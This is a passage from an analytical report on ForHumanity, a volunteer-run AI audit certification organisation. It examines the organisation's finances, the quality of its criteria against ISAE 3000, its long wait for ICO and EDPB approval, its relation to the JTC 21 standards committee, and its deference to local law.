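Carrier said in about mid-2024 that "numerous groups" license the work. Given these receipts, most of them must pay small sums or nothing. This could be because they have not yet sold many audits or services, since they owe fees only when they earn revenue. But fee income fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, when the EU's AI Act was becoming law and interest in compliance should have been growing.

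The fees covered 27 per cent of the $63,369 that ForHumanity spent in 2024. The largest expense was Carrier's pay of $40,000, so ForHumanity's description of itself as "all-volunteer" on its registration page is not quite right. At 60 hours a week, he earned about $13 an hour, less than the local minimum wage of $16.

ForHumanity has received more from gifts than from fees over the five years, mainly because of the $70,000 it was given in 2023. The public copy of the return omits donors' names. The GoFundMe appeal had raised only $1,651 of its $10,000 goal, from 25 donations.

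Licence fees help maintain the schemes, which rely mainly on unpaid labour. This reliance makes ForHumanity cheap to run and makes it hard for any single client to use its fees to apply pressure. It also leaves little money for a paid editor, an outside legal review or a replacement for Carrier if he stopped. ForHumanity spent $34,232 more than it received in 2024 and ended the year with $2,718, enough for about two weeks of spending at the 2024 rate.

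## Quality and legitimacy of volunteer-drafted criteria

ForHumanity has little money for outside lawyers or editors, so it relies on its volunteers to get the criteria right. Auditors already have a way to judge whether a set of criteria is any good. ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of things other than company accounts, requires five characteristics, which Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, cite in their own proposal for AI audits:

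- **Relevance:** the result helps the people who rely on it to make a decision.
- **Completeness:** the criteria omit nothing that could change that decision.
- **Reliability:** different auditors would reach much the same result.
- **Neutrality:** the criteria do not tilt the result.
- **Understandability:** the people who rely on the result can follow it.

### One criterion, five tests

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the British GDPR scheme's requirement for AI components that a company gets from a supplier. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the requirement, a controller that uses a processor's AI component must document that the component has its own certificate from one of three ForHumanity schemes. Which scheme applies depends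 on whether the processor built the component using personal data from people in the UK, built it without such data, or built it jointly with the controller or under contract to it.

The requirement is clearly relevant. An employer that screens applicants with a model it bought can't vouch for the data behind the model, and anyone relying on the employer's certificate would want someone to have checked that data.

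The certificate criterion is less reliable than it looks because its three cases overlap. An auditor can easily check whether a certificate exists, but not always which one is required. Suppose a software firm builds a CV-ranking tool under contract to a bank and uses only synthetic data. The firm fits both the second and third cases, which require certificates under different schemes, so two careful auditors could demand different certificates.

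The quoted text requires no certificate, however, if the bank downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers, because the model's developer then handles no data for the bank and so is not a processor. The bank may know even less about how the developer trained such a model. Other criteria in the scheme may cover this gap.

Neutrality is the biggest problem, because only ForHumanity's certificates count. A supplier with a certificate from a rival scheme, even one that a regulator has approved, would have to pay for a second audit by a ForHumanity licensee, and ForHumanity would earn a fee. ForHumanity could instead let the supplier show that its existing certificate meets the same requirements, which would address any concern that general privacy schemes give too little attention to AI.

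A privacy lawyer could understand the requirement, but a rejected applicant would depend on the public version of the auditor's report. ForHumanity lets the applicable law determine what goes into that version, so in some countries the applicant may learn very little. Lam and colleagues would require every audit to include a public report with enough information for readers to understand whether the system complies.

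She would also need to check which system the certificate covers, because the company chooses it. According to the page for ForHumanity's *UK GDPR* scheme, the auditor examines only what is named in the contract. The manual requires the company to justify leaving out connected systems and to avoid a misleading description. Even so, a company with ten AI systems could certify its best one and advertise the certificate.

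### Do the documents show that a system is safe?

Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor judges the evidence. They think direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they base their own procedure on indirect verification because it is cheaper at scale and because auditors who run the tests may be poor judges of their own work. ForHumanity's criteria mostly require documents, so they also tend toward indirect verification.

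ForHumanity can reasonably answer the criticism that it only checks paperwork. Its manual requires a company to have evidence that it acted on the risks it identified. The certification body can withdraw a certificate if the system drifts from its original purpose or the company misses its own documented thresholds. The British GDPR scheme also excludes any system so autonomous that its operator can't stop it from processing data or make it delete personal data. An auditor could test this by asking for a deletion and then looking for the record.

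The manual provides for physical testing, but none of its examples involves giving an AI system difficult cases and examining its answers. The certification body may choose among three kinds of test, one of which is only reading records of past events, such as the company's response to someone who asked for a copy of her data. The other examples, restoring a backup and inspecting network traffic, are ordinary IT checks.

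In their 2021 submission to NIST, Carrier and colleagues wrote that audits cover evidence of validity and reliability, and indicators that the system stays within its purpose. They described any further testing of production-ready systems as "beyond the scope" of the criteria. They still wanted such tests, and proposed checking a system's environment and outputs after release, modelled on the work of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

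A ForHumanity certificate is better evidence about an organisation than about its product. It can show that someone is responsible for finding problems and has a procedure for fixing them. This is useful because some harms happen just because nobody looked for problems. But a company can keep excellent records and still sell a dangerous system. A careful small firm can also fail an audit because it lacks a training log.

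Carrier told Pondering AI that OpenAI had "no chance in hell" of passing an independent audit. If he is right, the criteria are at least hard to meet. But without an audit, nobody can tell whether OpenAI would fail because its products are unsafe or because it lacks the required committees and documents.

A field trial would help settle such questions. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer and Kowald, 2026) describes a complete self-certification of a facial emotion recognition system using a rival set of criteria, the AI assessment catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. ForHumanity mentions no comparable trial and names no certified company on the pages for its two British schemes.

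There is some evidence that auditors use ForHumanity's training. The American audit firm BABL AI writes in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* that its auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate for New York bias audits and follow ForHumanity's code of ethics. This is weaker evidence that auditors use ForHumanity's criteria, because Lam and colleagues, who all list BABL AI as an affiliation, derived their own criteria for the New York law. One of them, Shea Brown, appears on ForHumanity's board page, so they are not complete outsiders.

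### Five years with the British regulator

Approval by a regulator would be better evidence of quality, because regulators gain nothing from ForHumanity's success. ForHumanity has sought approval from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority. In September 2021, Carrier and colleagues described the GDPR scheme as already submitted. In July 2026, ForHumanity still listed the scheme, then at version 2.6, as "in progress". Volunteers began ForHumanity's *Children's Code* scheme in March 2021, and in August 2026 its page still listed it as "waiting for approval by ICO".

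The official record is consistent with this. None of the five schemes that the ICO had approved by February 2024 is ForHumanity's. ICO (2024) announced the fifth, for legal services, that month. The fourth covered training and qualifications, according to Biometric Update's *Fourth UK GDPR certification scheme covering work credentials approved*. The other three are listed in the A–H section of the ICO's register and cover the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and age-appropriate design.

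The volunteers must be particularly disappointed that the ICO has approved a competitor's age-appropriate design scheme while ForHumanity's is still pending. Both schemes cover the Children's Code, which is formally called the Age Appropriate Design Code.

ForHumanity does not explain the delay on either page. One possible cause is a difference in emphasis. In its *Certification FAQs*, the ICO accepts that policies and procedures matter but wants certification to focus on whether an organisation's actual use of personal data complies with the law. ForHumanity's GDPR scheme puts great weight on governance. It requires an algorithmic risk committee, an ethics committee and a children's data committee, and recommends a fourth committee to support the data protection officer. The ICO also considers market demand, which it discusses at some length in *How do we develop a certification scheme?*,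 and ForHumanity's small fee income would not help to show that demand exists.

The wait has also created more work. Britain changed its data protection law in June 2025, and the ICO is reviewing even the schemes it has already approved.

A third submission went to New York's city council. ForHumanity's *NYC Bias Audit* page lists that scheme as "in progress" too, at version 1.0, although the city has enforced its law on hiring software since 2023.

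### The European submission

Carrier told Pondering AI that ForHumanity had submitted a GDPR scheme in Europe and hoped it would be the first for AI. The scheme covers only controllers. In August 2026, ForHumanity was still describing what the scheme could do "if approved", and did not name the authority it had been submitted to.

A national data protection authority normally examines a scheme first. If it intends to approve the scheme, it must ask for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. Approved schemes are then listed in the EDPB's public register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*. At least 16 of the register's 17 entries are other organisations' schemes or rules for accrediting certification bodies. The EDPB's *Certification* page, which lists the board's documents on the subject, includes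 no opinion on a ForHumanity scheme between December 2024 and April 2026. ForHumanity's scheme has therefore probably not advanced beyond the national authority's review.

### What a review looks for

The board's review of a German scheme gives a good idea of what ForHumanity can expect. TÜV NORD, a large testing and certification company, drafted a catalogue of GDPR criteria for IT systems. The authority in North Rhine-Westphalia was ready to approve it and asked for the board's opinion in April 2025. In *Opinion 16/2025* (EDPB, 2025), the board concluded that the criteria could lead to inconsistent application of the GDPR and made 14 recommendations, plus some milder suggestions.

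Some of the faults were clerical. Several criteria referred to others that TÜV NORD had deleted, and one cited the wrong paragraph of the law. Other criteria required documentation to a "sufficient" extent or "appropriate processes" without always explaining those terms, and the board wanted definitions so that auditors could check the criteria consistently.

The remaining faults were legal. For example, TÜV NORD required companies to ensure that a person's objection to the use of her data was "realized within one month". The board pointed out that this confused a company's duty to tell her within a month what it has done about her request with its separate duty to stop using the data. The board also found that TÜV NORD had not treated fairness as a principle to assess in its own right, and had been unclear about when companies must tell people that they hold their data.

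TÜV NORD's scheme is now in the register, so such a list of faults does not necessarily keep a scheme out. The list also shows that paid professionals make the kinds of mistakes critics might expect from volunteers.

ForHumanity would probably face similar objections. In the submission to NIST, Carrier and colleagues call for "contextually sufficient" accuracy, validity and reliability, which raises the same question of what "sufficient" means. ForHumanity leaves much of the answer to its Body of Knowledge, which gives auditors examples and thresholds. According to the manual, however, this material is not binding, so two auditors could read it differently and both be within the rules.

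The board's review is also limited to the text of the criteria, and the board does not approve the methods that auditors use to check them. A company could conclude from approval that ForHumanity's volunteers had read the GDPR correctly, but not that audits under the scheme catch bad systems.

### ForHumanity and the official standards committee

The official counterpart to ForHumanity's volunteers for the EU AI Act is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that is writing the Act's harmonised standards. ForHumanity attended the committee's November 2025 plenary.

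| | ForHumanity | JTC 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Anyone may register and comment | National standards bodies nominate experts, and some European organisations send representatives |
| Final decision | ForHumanity, by a procedure it only partly describes | National standards bodies vote |
| Access to the text | Members see drafts, and finished documents are free | Mostly participants see drafts, apart from a public comment stage, and standards bodies usually sell the result |
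| Legal effect | None under the AI Act | Presumed compliance with the matching parts of the Act, once the Commission has published the reference |

ForHumanity is easier to join than JTC 21 and its texts are easier to read, but JTC 21 has clearer decision-making rules and its standards will have far more legal force. ForHumanity offers its own AI Act scheme as a way for auditors to "confirm conformity with the act", but a company that passes gets no presumption of compliance. It would still have to persuade a regulator that the volunteers had interpreted the law correctly. Approval of the GDPR scheme wouldn't bring one either, because the EDPB treats certification as voluntary and leaves a certified company fully responsible for compliance.

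For now, the volunteers benefit from the committee's slowness. Autischer and Kowald noted in January 2026 that the harmonised standards were still incomplete, and a company that wants to prepare needs something to work from. Once the standards are complete, the company will have much less reason to pay for an audit against ForHumanity's criteria, unless ForHumanity aligns them with the standards or covers risks that the standards omit.

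ForHumanity also claims to be better protected from industry influence. In the manual, it calls its criteria "impervious to corporate dilution and undue influence", though "considerate of corporate wisdom". The concern is fair, because official standards take years of meetings, and a large technology company can pay several employees to attend while a charity may struggle to send one.

But "impervious" is too strong a word for ForHumanity's resistance to corporate influence. Registration is open, so employees of the same companies can join and comment on the criteria during working hours, while other volunteers do so in the evening. The code of conduct doesn't require contributors to disclose conflicts of interest. ForHumanity's real protection is its editorial control, since it can reject a comment however many people support it. That works only if the people in control are independent and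 well informed. In JTC 21, a company that wants to weaken a standard has to win over delegations from several countries, although some companies have done so in other fields.

### Deference to local law

ForHumanity doesn't claim that its volunteers have any authority over the public. Carrier told Pondering AI that ForHumanity defers to governments and regulators wherever they choose to take charge of the rules. In the manual, ForHumanity places the laws and shared morals of each jurisdiction "above all other factors", and says this leaves governance questions to elected officials.

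ForHumanity supports gender equality, but it will leave that principle out of criteria for a country that does not hold it. An auditor there could presumably certify a hiring system that ranks women below equally qualified men, and the company could display ForHumanity's mark.

ForHumanity's "non-negotiable elements", which can't be varied locally, include transparency, disclosure, independence, risk management and ethical oversight. A government can therefore remove equality between men and women from the criteria, but not the ethics committee. This makes sense for an organisation that mainly audits procedures, but it means that a certificate from one country may not show how a system treats people in another.

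The appeal to elected officials also doesn't work everywhere. ForHumanity has written a scheme for the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre. Dubai has no elected legislature, so deference there means following the government in power, whether or not the public chose it.

ForHumanity can defer to a democracy's laws only if it reads them correctly. The manual wrongly gives socioeconomic status as an example of a protected characteristic in Scotland. Britain's Equality Act lists nine protected characteristics, including age, disability and race, but socioeconomic status is not one of them. Scotland does require certain public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce socioeconomic disadvantage, and the volunteers may have confused the two. A criterion based on this mistake could make a private employer test its software for a form of discrimination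 that the Act doesn't prohibit. Such testing might be a good idea, but the requirement would come from the volunteers rather than Parliament.

When a clear law conflicts with the volunteers' values, they defer to the law. But much of their work covers matters that the law leaves vague or doesn't address, such as the compulsory committees and the training against automation bias. A regulator that reviews a scheme can remove such additions or adopt them as its own. ForHumanity is still waiting for that review of its British and European schemes, and it expects no government to offer one for many of its other schemes.

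In those cases, ForHumanity depends on voluntary adoption. Carrier told Pondering AI that this is already starting, because corporate buyers now ask AI suppliers about bias and data protection. A buyer and a supplier can agree on any rules they like and consult a lawyer first, but the people the system will judge are not party to the contract. ForHumanity describes the certification body as a "proxy for the public", but the audited company chooses and pays that body. A job applicant who thinks the criteria are too weak can register with ForHumanity and comment, alongside the 3,200 contributors that ForHumanity reported in July 2026, but only if she knows that the criteria exist.
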